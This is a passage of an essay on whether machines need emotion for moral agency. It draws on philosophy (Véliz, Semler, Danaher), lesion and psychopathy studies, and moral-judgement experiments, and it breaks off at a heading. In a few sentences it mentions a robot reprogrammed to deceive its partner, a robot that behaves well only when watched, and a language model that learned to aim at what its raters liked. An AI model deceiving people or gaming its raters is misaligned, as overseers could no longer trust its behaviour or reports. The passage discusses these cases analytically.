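Comparing emotionless machines to psychopaths overlooks that psychopaths are dangerous partly because they want things for themselves at other people's expense. The psychologist Bertram Malle, whose work Sharkey discusses, suggests that robots need empathy less than people do because they have no tendency to be selfish.

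But a machine can have harmful goals without being selfish. The roboticists Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield programmed a robot to warn a second robot, which stood in for a human, when the second robot was heading for the wrong one of two targets. They then made one version that raced its partner to the right target and another that deceived its partner. Winfield writes in Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, that changing less than one line of code could turn the ethical robot into a competitive or aggressive one. None of the versions felt anything, so unfeeling machines can be helpful or harmful. Still, nobody can reverse a kind person's sympathies so easily, which gives Coeckelbergh's worry some support.

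His own solution was that future robots might learn to appear to have emotions and to be fully moral. He thought this less troubling than it sounds, because human morality relies on appearances too. People cannot observe each other's feelings directly, so they judge them from faces, words and behaviour.

This is a reasonable account of how people come to accept one another as moral, but it does not remove the danger he described. Some psychopaths are good at seeming sorry, and a robot that looked remorseful would be no safer unless it also behaved well over time and when nobody was watching. If it did, people would have reason to trust its behaviour whether or not it looked remorseful.

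### Véliz's moral zombies

A philosophical zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves in the same way, but has no conscious experience. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, applies the idea to ethics. A moral zombie would give to charity, betray its friends and apologise, all without any sympathy or guilt. Véliz thinks algorithms are partly like this, because they help to decide who gets a job or goes to jail and feel nothing about it. She argues that neither can be a moral agent. Her argument can be written like this:

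1. To understand what it means to hurt someone, one must know from experience what pain is like.
2. A being that feels nothing cannot value anything.
3. A being that values nothing cannot act for moral reasons.
4. A moral agent must understand harm and be able to act for moral reasons.
5. Algorithms feel nothing.
6. So algorithms are not moral agents.

In the most detailed reply, *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), the philosopher Jen Semler argues that a being could have every capacity that moral agency requires without conscious experience.

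Véliz does not require people to have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because they have some idea of what pain is like. A few people are born unable to feel physical pain, and they can obviously be moral agents, but Véliz could reply that they know other kinds of suffering.

Semler replies that moral understanding always goes beyond a person's own experience. People know that it is wrong to hurt an octopus, though they cannot imagine what the octopus feels. A being with no experiences could learn how pain affects what people do, that they want it to stop, and that causing it is bad. Such a being would not know how pain feels, but Semler thinks it would know enough to work out its obligations.

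Semler's examples all involve people who have felt something, and perhaps we care about the octopus only because we know what our own pain is like. She admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim is partly speculative. She fairly asks Véliz's side to explain why a little experience of pain should matter so much to understanding morality in general, but Véliz could equally ask how anyone knows that a being with no experience would understand enough.

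Véliz writes that for a machine that feels nothing, values are only "items on a list", perhaps each with a numerical weight. She calls her view Humean, but Hume's argument from motivation shows at most that a moral agent must want something. It doesn't settle whether wanting requires feeling.

Semler thinks that wanting something does not require feeling anything. She imagines a teacher, Thea, who wants a marker to write on the whiteboard, and who need not feel anything in wanting it. Véliz might answer that Thea wants the marker only because she cares about something else, such as sharing what she knows. Semler replies that this more basic desire need not come with any particular feeling either. Perhaps Thea need not feel something at every moment, but it is harder to believe that she could care about teaching if she had never enjoyed it or minded when it went badly.

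Whether acting on moral reasons requires valuing depends on what "valuing" means. If it means feeling that something matters, a being without feelings clearly cannot value anything, but it might still act for moral reasons. Semler describes a machine that believes helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right, and helps for that reason. It would act differently if the reasons changed, for example if it learned that the stranger was carrying stolen goods. If "valuing" means giving something weight and acting accordingly, moral action probably does require it, but Véliz has not shown that a machine without feelings cannot value things in this sense. Her argument works only if, under a single meaning of "valuing", moral action requires valuing and a machine without feelings cannot value anything.

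Véliz says that when a robot carries someone's shopping, the person's tired arms are not a reason for the robot, which is only following an instruction. She also says people can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only program it differently. That was true of most software in 2021, but people now often change a language model's answer by giving it reasons. Véliz could still say that the reasons do not matter to the model, while Semler would ask how far the model can understand them and use them in new cases.

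Véliz admits she cannot prove algorithms feel nothing, but she cannot prove that about rocks either. She thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that algorithms feel. If engineers built a machine that could suffer, her argument would not rule it out as a moral agent.

Even if all its premises are true, the argument does not show that unfeeling machines make bad decisions. A moral zombie, by definition, does exactly what a human being would do, so a wise judge's zombie double would give the same verdicts as the judge.

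Véliz also questions the quality of machines' decisions. A programmer cannot write "do not cause suffering" directly into a machine, so they might tell it not to make people cry instead. The machine would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccinations, but new cases would keep turning up. This is a good reason to distrust a machine that follows a short list of rules, even if it has feelings. A language model learns from a vast number of examples and does not need a rule about crying, but it may have learned to aim at something that only resembles goodness, such as what its human raters liked.

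### Acting for the right reasons

In 2015, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued against autonomous weapons partly on the grounds that moral judgement cannot be reduced to rules, so programmers cannot give it to a machine. Semler answers that this is a problem with how people program machines and is unrelated to consciousness.

In their other argument, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser allow that an autonomous weapon might always choose the right target. They imagine a racist who joins the army because he wants to kill members of a group he hates. His country happens to be fighting a just war against them, and he kills only people whom a good soldier would also kill. Many people would still object to sending him, because he acts for the wrong reasons. They argue that an autonomous weapon does not act for the right reasons either.

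But the weapon does not hate anyone. Having no motive seems less bad than having an evil one, and we do not usually object to a guided missile for lacking good intentions. Someone living near the target would care more about the weapon's accuracy than its reasons. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser may have found something objectionable about letting a machine decide whom to kill, but since they assume that the weapon chooses correctly, their argument cannot show that it decides badly.

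### Whether emotion needs a living body

Sharkey doubts that robots will become moral agents, because human morality seems to have grown out of biology. She draws on the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who traces morality to the brain chemistry that bonds mammals to their young. A mother feels awful when her infant is in danger and feels pleasure when it is safe. Humans extend this concern to other people, and they learn social rules through the pain of disapproval. Sharkey asks how robots, which have no living bodies and cannot care about themselves, could care about others.

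Danaher (2019), in *Should we create artificial moral agents?*, examines an argument that robots cannot be moral agents. It has three premises: moral agency requires emotions such as sympathy, shame and resentment; only living things can have these emotions; and robots cannot be living things. Danaher questions whether only living things can have these emotions. He says that living creatures are extremely complicated biochemical machines, and that modern biology has found no unbridgeable gap between them and inanimate matter.

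Danaher seems right that Churchland's account explains how mammals came to care but does not show that nothing else could. That gives no reason to think any robot already cares, and most of Sharkey's practical advice does not depend on what is possible in principle. She recommends keeping robots out of situations that demand moral competence, such as deciding which children in a classroom deserve punishment. Her main evidence was that each of the "ethical" robots she examined worked only in a narrow setting, such as reminding patients to take their medicine. Language models can discuss far more kinds of situation, so that evidence has little bearing on them.

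### Blame and punishment

The critics have a stronger argument about responsibility. Véliz points out that locking a robot in a cell would not punish it, because it does not value its freedom. She worries that blaming a machine will let its designers and owners escape blame, and that designers who expect this will be more reckless.

The Andersons largely agree. In their contribution to Poulsen and colleagues, they say machines lack the qualities that would make them morally responsible. They think this is good, because they want the people who designed and built a machine to be blamed for its unethical behaviour. So they can accept that an unfeeling machine is not responsible and still expect it to decide better than most people.

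Semler is less sure that such a machine could never be responsible. If a zombie hurts someone, explains why its action was wrong and offers compensation, she sees no clear reason to excuse it just because it does not know what being hurt feels like. But some philosophers think responsibility depends on emotions such as resentment and guilt, and Semler accepts that her argument will not persuade them.

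If a machine is not responsible for what it does and its designers could not have predicted it, it is difficult in practice to decide who is responsible. Formosa and Ryan compare the owner of such a machine to the owner of a dog, who can be responsible for what the dog does without fully controlling it. The law could require manufacturers to accept liability, or make everyone who uses a self-driving car buy insurance. Either measure would compensate the victims, though some would still want to see a particular person punished.

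Responsibility can also affect the quality of decisions, because people who fear blame tend to take more care. A machine may not need that fear if its developers are liable for its mistakes and test it thoroughly.

### Whether a machine needs emotion to decide well

Formosa and Ryan accept that good human decisions may require emotion, but doubt that all good decisions do. They give the example of a car that must either hit a tree, killing the person inside, or kill a child in the road. A human driver would have no time to think and would act on instinct, while a computer might have time to weigh moral considerations. The computer's choice would not necessarily be better, since its makers could have given it bad priorities, but its lack of panic would be an advantage.

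Semler acknowledges that feelings help people notice that a situation is morally serious and act quickly enough to make a difference. A machine without feelings would need another way to do both. Critics who want to show that it could not decide well would have to identify something that good decisions require and that only a being with feelings could detect or weigh properly. Docherty suggests that the value of a human life is one such thing. If she is right, unfeeling machines should make recognisable mistakes about when killing is justified, and researchers could look for these mistakes in simulations.

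### Which decisions to leave to machines

The Andersons want to build moral machines, but they would not let one act on its own in any area where ethicists disagree about what it should do. They note that many ethical decisions, such as when a care robot should offer help, are much less contentious than those about life and death. Under their rule, a machine probably could not decide Ruth's eviction on its own, since reasonable people disagree about how much mercy should count.

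In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler (2025) gives a different reason for limiting machine decision-making. She supposes that engineers have built machines that reason well about morality and respond to moral reasons, but feel nothing. There seems to be no reason to prefer one of two equally competent human doctors, but Semler thinks there can be a reason to prefer a human to an equally competent machine. A human can be wronged and feels emotions, while this machine cannot be wronged and has at most something that functions like emotion. She thinks this difference matters for decisions that involve relationships or certain kinds of responsibility.

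A family might want the recommendation to turn off a ventilator to come from a doctor who can feel sorry for them, not from a machine. That preference seems reasonable if the doctor and the machine are equally good, but it is harder to defend if the machine makes far fewer mistakes, because the patient would then face a greater risk of a wrong decision.

Misselhorn also thinks machines may make moral decisions in some areas but not others. In an October interview with Perfil (*Catrin Misselhorn*, 2026), she says that morality depends on context, including people's relationships. A parent may save their own children first, but programmers could not turn this into a general rule for cars, because other people's children have the same right to protection. If machines are to make life-and-death decisions, she thinks the state should choose the principles, because it has a duty to protect its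 citizens and private companies should not have this power. But the same duty would forbid the state to choose a principle that sacrifices innocent people to save a larger number.

Misselhorn regards empathy as one of the roots of morality, but her argument about cars does not depend on it. A car that felt sympathy would raise the same problem if someone had fixed its priorities in advance.

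## Patients and offenders with impaired emotion

In 1985, the neuroscientists Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient, EVR, who seemed to reason well but made terrible decisions. He had been prudent and responsible until he was 35, when surgery to remove a brain tumour damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. According to *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017), EVR then lost his job because he was unreliable and disorganised, and he started an unwise business and went bankrupt. His long marriage ended, he began a short relationship with a disreputable partner, and he eventually had to move in with his parents.

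EVR scored normally or better on nearly every standard test of language, intelligence, attention and planning. Patients with this kind of damage often show blunted feelings and little empathy or guilt, and they sweat less than other people when they look at disturbing pictures. Damasio thought that such patients decide badly because they have lost the emotional reactions that guide other people. If he is right, taking away a person's emotions does not make their decisions more rational.

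### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily). When a choice turns out badly, the person's body reacts, perhaps with a racing heart or a knot in the stomach, and the brain stores a link between that kind of choice and that reaction. The next time the person considers a similar choice, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex triggers either the reaction itself or only the brain activity that represents it, so the option feels bad before the person has thought through its consequences. Good outcomes make options attractive in the same way. People may notice these signals as gut feelings, but Damasio thought they could also work unconsciously.

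Suppose a shopkeeper once lent her savings to a charming stranger and lost the money. When another charming stranger asks for a loan, her stomach tightens before she has looked at his figures, so she refuses or at least checks them carefully. EVR could have listed the risks as well as she could, but on Damasio's account none of them would have felt like a warning. He would have had to compare the consequences of every option, without a gut feeling to help him rule some out first.

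### The Iowa gambling task

Standard tests did not detect the problem, so Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994), in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, introduced a card game that was meant to resemble decisions in real life. Players start with a loan of $2,000 in play money and draw 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card wins something, but some cards also carry a loss. Nobody tells the players how the decks differ or when the game will end. *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* describes how the decks pay over ten cards:

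| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in ten cards | Result over ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

The expected value of a card is the average result of drawing it many times. Every card in deck B pays $100, but one in ten also loses $1,250, so the expected value is 100 − 0.1 × 1,250 = −$25. Every card in deck D pays $50, and one in ten also loses $250, so the expected value is 50 − 0.1 × 250 = +$25. A player who drew all 100 cards from the bad decks would lose $2,500 on average, which is more than the loan.

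Healthy players tried all the decks and gradually moved to C and D. Patients with ventromedial damage kept preferring A and B. When the researchers recorded skin responses, healthy players began to sweat slightly just before drawing from a bad deck, but the patients did not. In *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes*, Bechara, Tranel and colleagues interpreted this to mean that the patients lacked the signals that mark a choice as good or bad.

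In 1997, the same group made the bolder claim that healthy players sweated before bad choices, and started to avoid them, while they still didn't know which decks were bad. The group had interrupted the game after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask players what they knew and how they felt about it. If so, the body guided players before they had any conscious reason to choose well.

### What the players knew

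Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that such open questions had missed much of what players knew, since people often keep tentative ideas to themselves. They had 20 students play the game and asked them to rate each deck, estimate its average result, and name the deck they would choose if they had to stay with one. Another 20 answered the original questions. Because the $100 decks look best at the start, Maia and McClelland counted a choice as good if it came from one of the two decks that had paid that player best so far.

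After 20 cards, most of the students who answered the detailed questions could already name one of their best decks. Those who chose well nearly always knew enough about the payoffs to justify the choice. Students knew which decks were good more reliably than they chose them.

These results remove the main reason for believing that unconscious signals play a part, though, as Maia and McClelland acknowledge, they do not rule it out. The students might have sweated because they knew a deck was dangerous, or because of the size of the possible wins and losses. Maia and McClelland cite an experiment by Tomb and colleagues, who changed the game so that the good decks had the larger wins and losses. Players then sweated more before choosing the good decks, and still chose them more often.

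Bechara, Damasio and colleagues defended the hypothesis in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005). They pointed out that Maia and McClelland had tested no patients and measured no skin responses. They also wrote that the hypothesis concerns what happens between knowing something and acting on it, whether or not the process is conscious. Fernie and Tunney later measured both knowledge and skin responses in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge* (2013). Most of their players knew enough to choose well after about 40 cards. Until then, their skin responses before each choice did not distinguish the good decks from the bad ones.

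The patients' losses still need explaining. Maia and McClelland suggest that the patients had trouble giving up a habit. Deck B pays out $100 repeatedly before its first big loss, so players have to abandon a deck that has paid them well. The neuroscientists Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at first, and patients with ventromedial damage then did about as well as healthy people. In a simpler task that rewarded one choice and then switched to rewarding the other, similar patients learned the first rule normally but were slow to change.

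The gambling task therefore gives little support to the idea that people's bodies react to the bad decks before they consciously know which decks are bad. But some patients kept losing even though they could correctly identify the bad decks. In healthy people, something turns that knowledge into a change of behaviour, and the patients' brain damage interferes with it. Emotion could plausibly play this role, but the task cannot show that it does.

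The same region may also contribute to mistakes. In *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* (2021), Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues asked people to choose the option more likely to win and then bet on it. How much healthy people bet depended partly on irrelevant things, such as the size of their last bet. Patients with medial prefrontal damage showed less of this bias. Nearly all of them had damage on only one side, so they may have been less impaired than EVR.

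### Harming one person to save several

To test whether damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex changes moral judgement, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, gave 50 imaginary scenarios to six patients with this damage on both sides of the brain. They compared these patients with 12 others whose brain damage spared regions important for emotion, and with 12 healthy people. The six patients had IQs between 84 and 143. All six had weak skin responses to emotional pictures, and nearly all had severely reduced empathy, embarrassment and guilt.

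The groups gave similar answers to scenarios with no moral content, and to moral dilemmas in which the harm was indirect, such as diverting a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. They differed over direct harm, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. But all the patients rejected the action in eight direct-harm scenarios on which almost everyone agreed, including one about abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it.

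The whole difference came from 13 harder dilemmas, such as whether to smother one's own baby to save several people. The patients' odds of approving were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the other brain-damaged group. For example, if healthy people approved 30 per cent of the time (odds of 3 to 7), the patients would approve about 67 per cent of the time.

Koenigs and colleagues think the patients still knew the ordinary moral rules, such as not harming people and saving as many as possible. The patients answered like everyone else when the rules agreed, but when the rules conflicted, they lacked the strong aversion to the harm that other people felt. This is good evidence that emotion affects how people settle some moral conflicts, but it does not show that the patients settled them badly, and a utilitarian would say they got more of the answers right.

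Other findings make it harder to see the patients as clear-headed utilitarians. Schneider and Koenigs report that such patients are unusually lenient about failed attempts to harm someone. If a man puts what he believes is poison in a colleague's coffee and it turns out to be sugar, most people condemn him strongly, while the patients give more weight to the harmless outcome. But a utilitarian also has a good reason to condemn him, since he may try again.

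### Unfair offers

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept one dollar out of ten, but many people turn down low offers because they are angry at the unfairness. If ventromedial damage simply removed emotion, the patients should accept more of these offers than other people.

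*Irrational economic decision-making after ventromedial prefrontal damage* (Koenigs and Tranel, 2007) reports how patients with this damage responded to 22 proposals for splitting $10. They rejected offers of $3, $2 and $1 more often than the comparison groups did. Koenigs and Tranel concluded that the damage had left the patients less able to control their emotions, which fits reports from families and doctors that many such patients are irritable and quick to anger. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that these patients can feel less for other people and still become angrier than usual when somebody provokes them.

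Moretti, Dragone and di Pellegrino, in *Reward and Social Valuation Deficits Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Damage*, dispute that explanation. They tested seven patients, six people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 14 healthy people, and found the same high rate of rejection among the patients. They then repeated the game, changing only that each offer came with an envelope containing the cash. The patients now accepted low offers about as often as the other participants. The researchers estimated that the envelope raised the patients' chance of accepting by 54 percentage points.

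Anger alone does not explain this, because a low offer is just as insulting with an envelope as without one. The patients said they were no angrier than the other players, and the five whose skin responses the researchers measured reacted less to unfair offers than healthy people did. The patients rejected low offers from a computer as often as low offers from a person, while healthy people rejected the computer's less often. Moretti and colleagues think that money the patients could not yet see or hold had little value for them, so they had less reason to accept an unfair split.

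On either explanation, these patients are poor examples of pure reason. They may have too little of one emotion and too much of another, or they may have trouble caring about rewards that are abstract or far off. Someone who reasoned without any emotion would have had neither problem and would have accepted the dollar.

### Psychopathic offenders

Coeckelbergh compares rule-following robots with psychopaths, which raises the question of what psychopaths know about morality. Psychopathy is a personality disorder that involves shallow emotion, lack of empathy, impulsiveness and irresponsibility. Researchers usually assess it with the psychologist Robert Hare's checklist, which an interviewer scores using a long conversation and the person's records.

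In *A cognitive developmental approach to morality* (1995), the psychologist James Blair tested whether psychopaths distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. Young children do. They say talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but hitting another child would still be wrong. Blair compared ten psychopathic offenders in British secure hospitals with ten other offenders. The psychopaths did not make the distinction, and they were less likely to mention the victim's suffering when they explained why an act was wrong.

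Surprisingly, the offenders treated conventional rules as if they were moral, saying that breaking them would be wrong even with permission. Blair suggested that they wanted to appear reformed. If so, they may have known the difference between moral and conventional rules and hidden that they knew it.

In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl told 109 prisoners that half the acts on a list were moral wrongs and asked them to pick out which, so condemning everything would not help. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did, but intelligence and some individual components of psychopathy did. The result suggests that psychopathic offenders' moral knowledge is largely intact, although a prisoner could also do well by having learned which acts other people consider morally wrong.

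Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser gave dilemmas like those in the study by Koenigs and colleagues to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy people. All three groups showed the same pattern of answers, judging direct physical harm less acceptable than indirect harm even when both would save more lives. The title of their 2010 article, *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, states their conclusion.

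So either weak emotion does not always lead to more utilitarian answers, or the effect is too small to see in 14 people. In *Utilitarian moral judgment in psychopathy* (2012), however, Koenigs and other colleagues found that psychopaths with low anxiety were more willing than other prisoners to approve of direct harm that saved lives. That study included only 12 such men, so it does not settle the question.

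### Knowing and caring

Cima's conclusion also describes some of the brain-damaged patients quite well. Moretti's patients rated low offers as unfair, just as other players did, but behaved differently. According to Schneider and Koenigs, such patients give less money to strangers than others do, and repay less to strangers who have trusted them. In these cases, people with impaired emotion seem to know what others know, but the knowledge has less effect on what they do.

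Knowing and caring are not completely separate, however. The patients' judgements were unusual in the hardest dilemmas and in cases of failed attempts to harm. EVR had also had 35 years to learn right from wrong with his emotions intact. Schneider and Koenigs describe a study in which people whose damage dated from early childhood approved of violent, selfish acts that patients injured as adults rejected. People may need emotion to acquire some moral knowledge, even if they can keep most of it after losing the emotion.

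Evidence from these patients also bears on Hume's premise that moral judgements move people to act. The philosopher Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that people with ventromedial damage are counterexamples, because they sincerely judge that an act is wrong but lack the motivation to avoid it. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine replied that answering questions about imaginary cases is different from judging what one ought to do oneself in a real situation. Nobody has shown that the patients make the second kind of judgement and then ignore it. Hume's premise therefore survives, but if it covers only judgements about one's own situation, his followers must accept that someone can answer moral questions correctly without being moved by the answers.

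### From patients to machines

Brain scans can show that a region is active while people make moral judgements, but the activity might be a result of the judgement. If people judge differently after losing a region, that region probably contributes to the judgement. This is the great advantage of studying patients, but very few people have suitable damage. The dilemma study had six patients, and their difference from healthy people on the hardest dilemmas was only just statistically significant.

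Tumours, strokes and accidents also do not remove emotion while leaving everything else intact. A slow-growing tumour gives the brain time to adapt, while a head injury can damage connections far from the main wound. Patients with ventromedial damage may recall events that never happened and have difficulty imagining the future, and either problem could impair their decisions. Psychopathy involves no injury, so researchers cannot compare the same person before and after one. Psychopathic offenders differ from other people in impulsiveness as well as emotion, and prisoners often have reasons to give the answers they think an interviewer wants.

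Even perfect evidence about patients would say little about a machine that never had emotions, since it might reach good decisions in another way. In the gambling task, for example, a program could keep a running average for each deck. After ten cards from each, its averages would be −25, −25, +25 and +25, and it would stay with decks C and D. Language models can also learn the game at a human-like pace, as Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*

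A defender of Damasio could call the program's averages somatic markers without a body, since they mark each deck as good or bad. Damasio has since proposed building machines with vulnerable bodies to look after. But the averages work without a body, and if they count as a counterpart to emotion, simple software already has one.

Some patients can partly make up for what they have lost. People with ventromedial damage are bad at recognising emotions in faces, partly because they look less at the eyes. Schneider and Koenigs report that these patients improved when researchers told them to look there. In healthy people, emotion may direct attention to the eyes automatically, but an instruction can partly replace it, and a programmer could give a machine a similar instruction.

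EVR would probably have passed a written exam on good judgement, and several patients could name the bad decks while they kept drawing from them. A machine could have the same fault for entirely different reasons, so developers have to test what it does as well as what it answers, especially when a choice that used to be rewarded no longer is.

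## Experiments on emotion in ordinary people's moral judgement

Researchers can induce an emotion in a healthy person, although they cannot remove one. For example, they can seat some people in a foul-smelling room and compare their moral judgements with those of people in an odourless one. Researchers ran many of these experiments to test a theory that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt proposed in 2001.

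### Haidt's social intuitionist model

*The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) begins with a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once while travelling together. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people who hear the story immediately say that it was wrong, and then look for reasons. Some mention inbreeding until they remember the contraception, and others mention emotional damage, although the story rules it out. Many eventually say they know it was wrong but can't explain why.

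Haidt concluded that moral reasoning rarely causes moral judgement. In his social intuitionist model, a person reaches a verdict suddenly, often with a feeling such as revulsion, and without knowing how they reached it. Conscious reasoning usually comes later, when somebody asks for a justification. The person then defends the verdict they already hold, while believing that they are weighing the evidence impartially. The model is "social" because these arguments can change other people's intuitions. Haidt allowed that people sometimes reason their way to a verdict alone, but he thought this was uncommon.

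In a 1993 study, Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias asked Americans and Brazilians about offensive but harmless acts, such as eating one's dead pet dog or cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most participants agreed that nobody was hurt, yet they usually called the acts wrong. Their answers about whether watching the act would bother them predicted their verdicts better than their answers about harm did.

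People who can't state a reason may still have one. English speakers know that "a big red car" sounds right and "a red big car" sounds wrong, though few can state the rule. They don't need an emotion to tell the difference. The psychologist Edward Royzman and colleagues also found in 2015 that many people did not believe that Julie and Mark would be unharmed. Haidt called his model a plausible alternative to older theories, not an established fact. He was describing how people judge, and he warned that following moral intuitions often leads to bad public policy.

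If Haidt is even partly right, people's explanations of their moral verdicts are a poor guide to what caused those verdicts. A language model's written reasons may have the same fault, but that alone would not make the model a worse judge than a person.

### The trolley and the footbridge

The philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene gives reasoning a larger role. He started from two dilemmas like those Koenigs and colleagues gave their patients, with a trolley in place of the boxcar. Most people say it is right to hit a switch that diverts the trolley from five people towards one (the trolley dilemma), but wrong to push a large stranger off a bridge to stop it (the footbridge dilemma), although in both cases one person dies and five are saved.

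*An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (Greene, 2001) reports two experiments. In each, Greene and his colleagues scanned the brains of nine participants as they considered 60 dilemmas. Some dilemmas were "personal", like the footbridge case or a plan to steal one person's organs to save five. Others were "impersonal", like the trolley case or keeping the money from a lost wallet. The rest, such as whether to take a bus or a train, had nothing to do with morality. The participants judged each proposed action appropriate or inappropriate.

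Personal dilemmas produced more activity in three brain areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion, and less in some areas linked to working memory. In the second experiment, the researchers also timed the answers. People took longer to approve of a personal action than to reject it, but there was no such delay with the other dilemmas. Greene interpreted the delay as the time people needed to overcome an emotional reaction. He compared it to the way people hesitate when they have to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in green.

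Greene used these results to develop the dual-process theory of moral judgement, which holds that quick emotional responses mostly support verdicts based on rights and duties, such as refusing to push the stranger, while slower, controlled reasoning mostly supports utilitarian verdicts. He compares the two processes to a camera's automatic settings and its manual mode. *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment*, a follow-up study by Greene, Nystrom and colleagues, reported that difficult personal dilemmas engaged brain regions associated with abstract reasoning and self-control. In a 2008 experiment, Greene and other colleagues had people watch for a particular digit in a moving stream of numbers while they considered dilemmas. This slowed their utilitarian answers but not their other answers, though it did not make utilitarian answers less common.

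Jonathan McGuire and colleagues overturned the original timing result in 2009, when they reanalysed the data and found that the effect depended on a few dilemmas in which almost nobody approved of the action, such as killing an unpleasant boss. Suppose people take six seconds to answer either way in cases like the footbridge, but three seconds to condemn the boss's murder. If half of all the "inappropriate" answers concern the boss, the "inappropriate" answers will average four and a half seconds and the approvals six, even though approving is not slower in any single dilemma. Greene accepted the criticism.

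The brain scans are also hard to interpret, because the areas that were more active in personal dilemmas are involved in other tasks too, such as recalling memories. The patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex approved of direct harm more often than other people did, which is probably better evidence for Greene's theory than either the scans or the response times.

The difference in verdicts, however, is very reliable. In 2022, Bence Bago and colleagues published a study of more than 27,000 people in 45 countries. In every group of cultures they compared, people were less willing to sacrifice someone if they had to push him with their own hands, though researchers disagree about why.

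### Experiments with disgust

Anger is awkward to use in these experiments because people usually get angry when they already think someone has done wrong. A bad smell can disgust people without any wrongdoing, so incidental disgust allows a cleaner test of whether a feeling by itself changes moral judgement.

In *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, Wheatley and Haidt (2005) hypnotised people to feel a flash of disgust whenever they read an ordinary word, either "take" or "often". The participants then judged stories about wrongdoing more harshly when the stories contained their word. Another story involved no wrongdoing. It described a student, Dan, who chose discussion topics that would interest both professors and students, and some people whose word appeared in it still condemned him.

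Simone Schnall, Haidt and two colleagues tried four other methods in *Disgust as embodied moral judgment* (2008). They used a foul-smelling spray, seated people at a filthy desk, asked them to remember something disgusting, or showed them a film scene of a man searching a filthy toilet. Each method made some participants' moral judgements harsher, but the last three worked only on people who pay close attention to their own bodies.

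In 2011, Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Jesse Prinz gave 57 people a bitter herbal drink, sweet fruit punch or water. Those who had the bitter drink judged acts such as shoplifting and taking bribes much more harshly than the others did.

Researchers usually measure such effects with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. At a *d* of 0, a disgusted person picked at random has a 50 per cent chance of judging more harshly than a random person from the comparison group. At a *d* of 1.1, roughly what Eskine's team found, the chance is about 78 per cent.

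Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 experiments, 19 of them unpublished. The average *d* was 0.11, which means that a randomly chosen person who had been made to feel disgust would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen person who had not about 53 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no effect. The average was 0.17 in the published experiments and 0.03 in the unpublished ones. The results of small experiments should scatter about equally on both sides of the average, but too many of the small published ones had large effects, as one would expect if researchers had tended not to publish weak results. When Landy and Goodwin used a standard correction that fills in the apparently missing studies, the effect fell to −0.01.

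The correction is partly guesswork, since small experiments might show larger effects for other reasons. But Landy and Goodwin think even 0.11 may be too high. Someone sitting at a filthy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter, and that annoyance, rather than disgust, could make their moral judgements harsher.

Schnall and her colleagues replied that the analysis had confirmed most of their findings. The analysis did show larger effects for tastes and smells than for pictures or memories. But one of its largest effects came from Eskine's small experiment, so it was important to know whether that result would replicate.

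Eleven student-led teams in the United States and Europe repeated it with 1,137 people. Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues combined the results in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* (2020). The effects below are in Hedges' *g*, which is almost the same as *d*, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Bitter drink compared with water | Bitter drink compared with sweet drink |
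|---|---|---|
| Eskine's experiment | 1.12 (0.41 to 1.83) | 1.28 (0.55 to 2.01) |
| The 11 replications | 0.10 (−0.06 to 0.26) | −0.05 (−0.19 to 0.09) |

Participants found the bitter drink disgusting, rating it 5.8 out of 7 on average, so the replications did not fail because the drink was too pleasant. In one analysis, among people who had not guessed what the experiment was about, those who had the bitter drink rated the acts 72 out of 100 for wrongness on average, against 68 for those who had water. This seemed to support the original claim, but people who drank sweet punch also averaged 72, which disgust can't easily explain.

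### Recent reviews, and what is left of the claim

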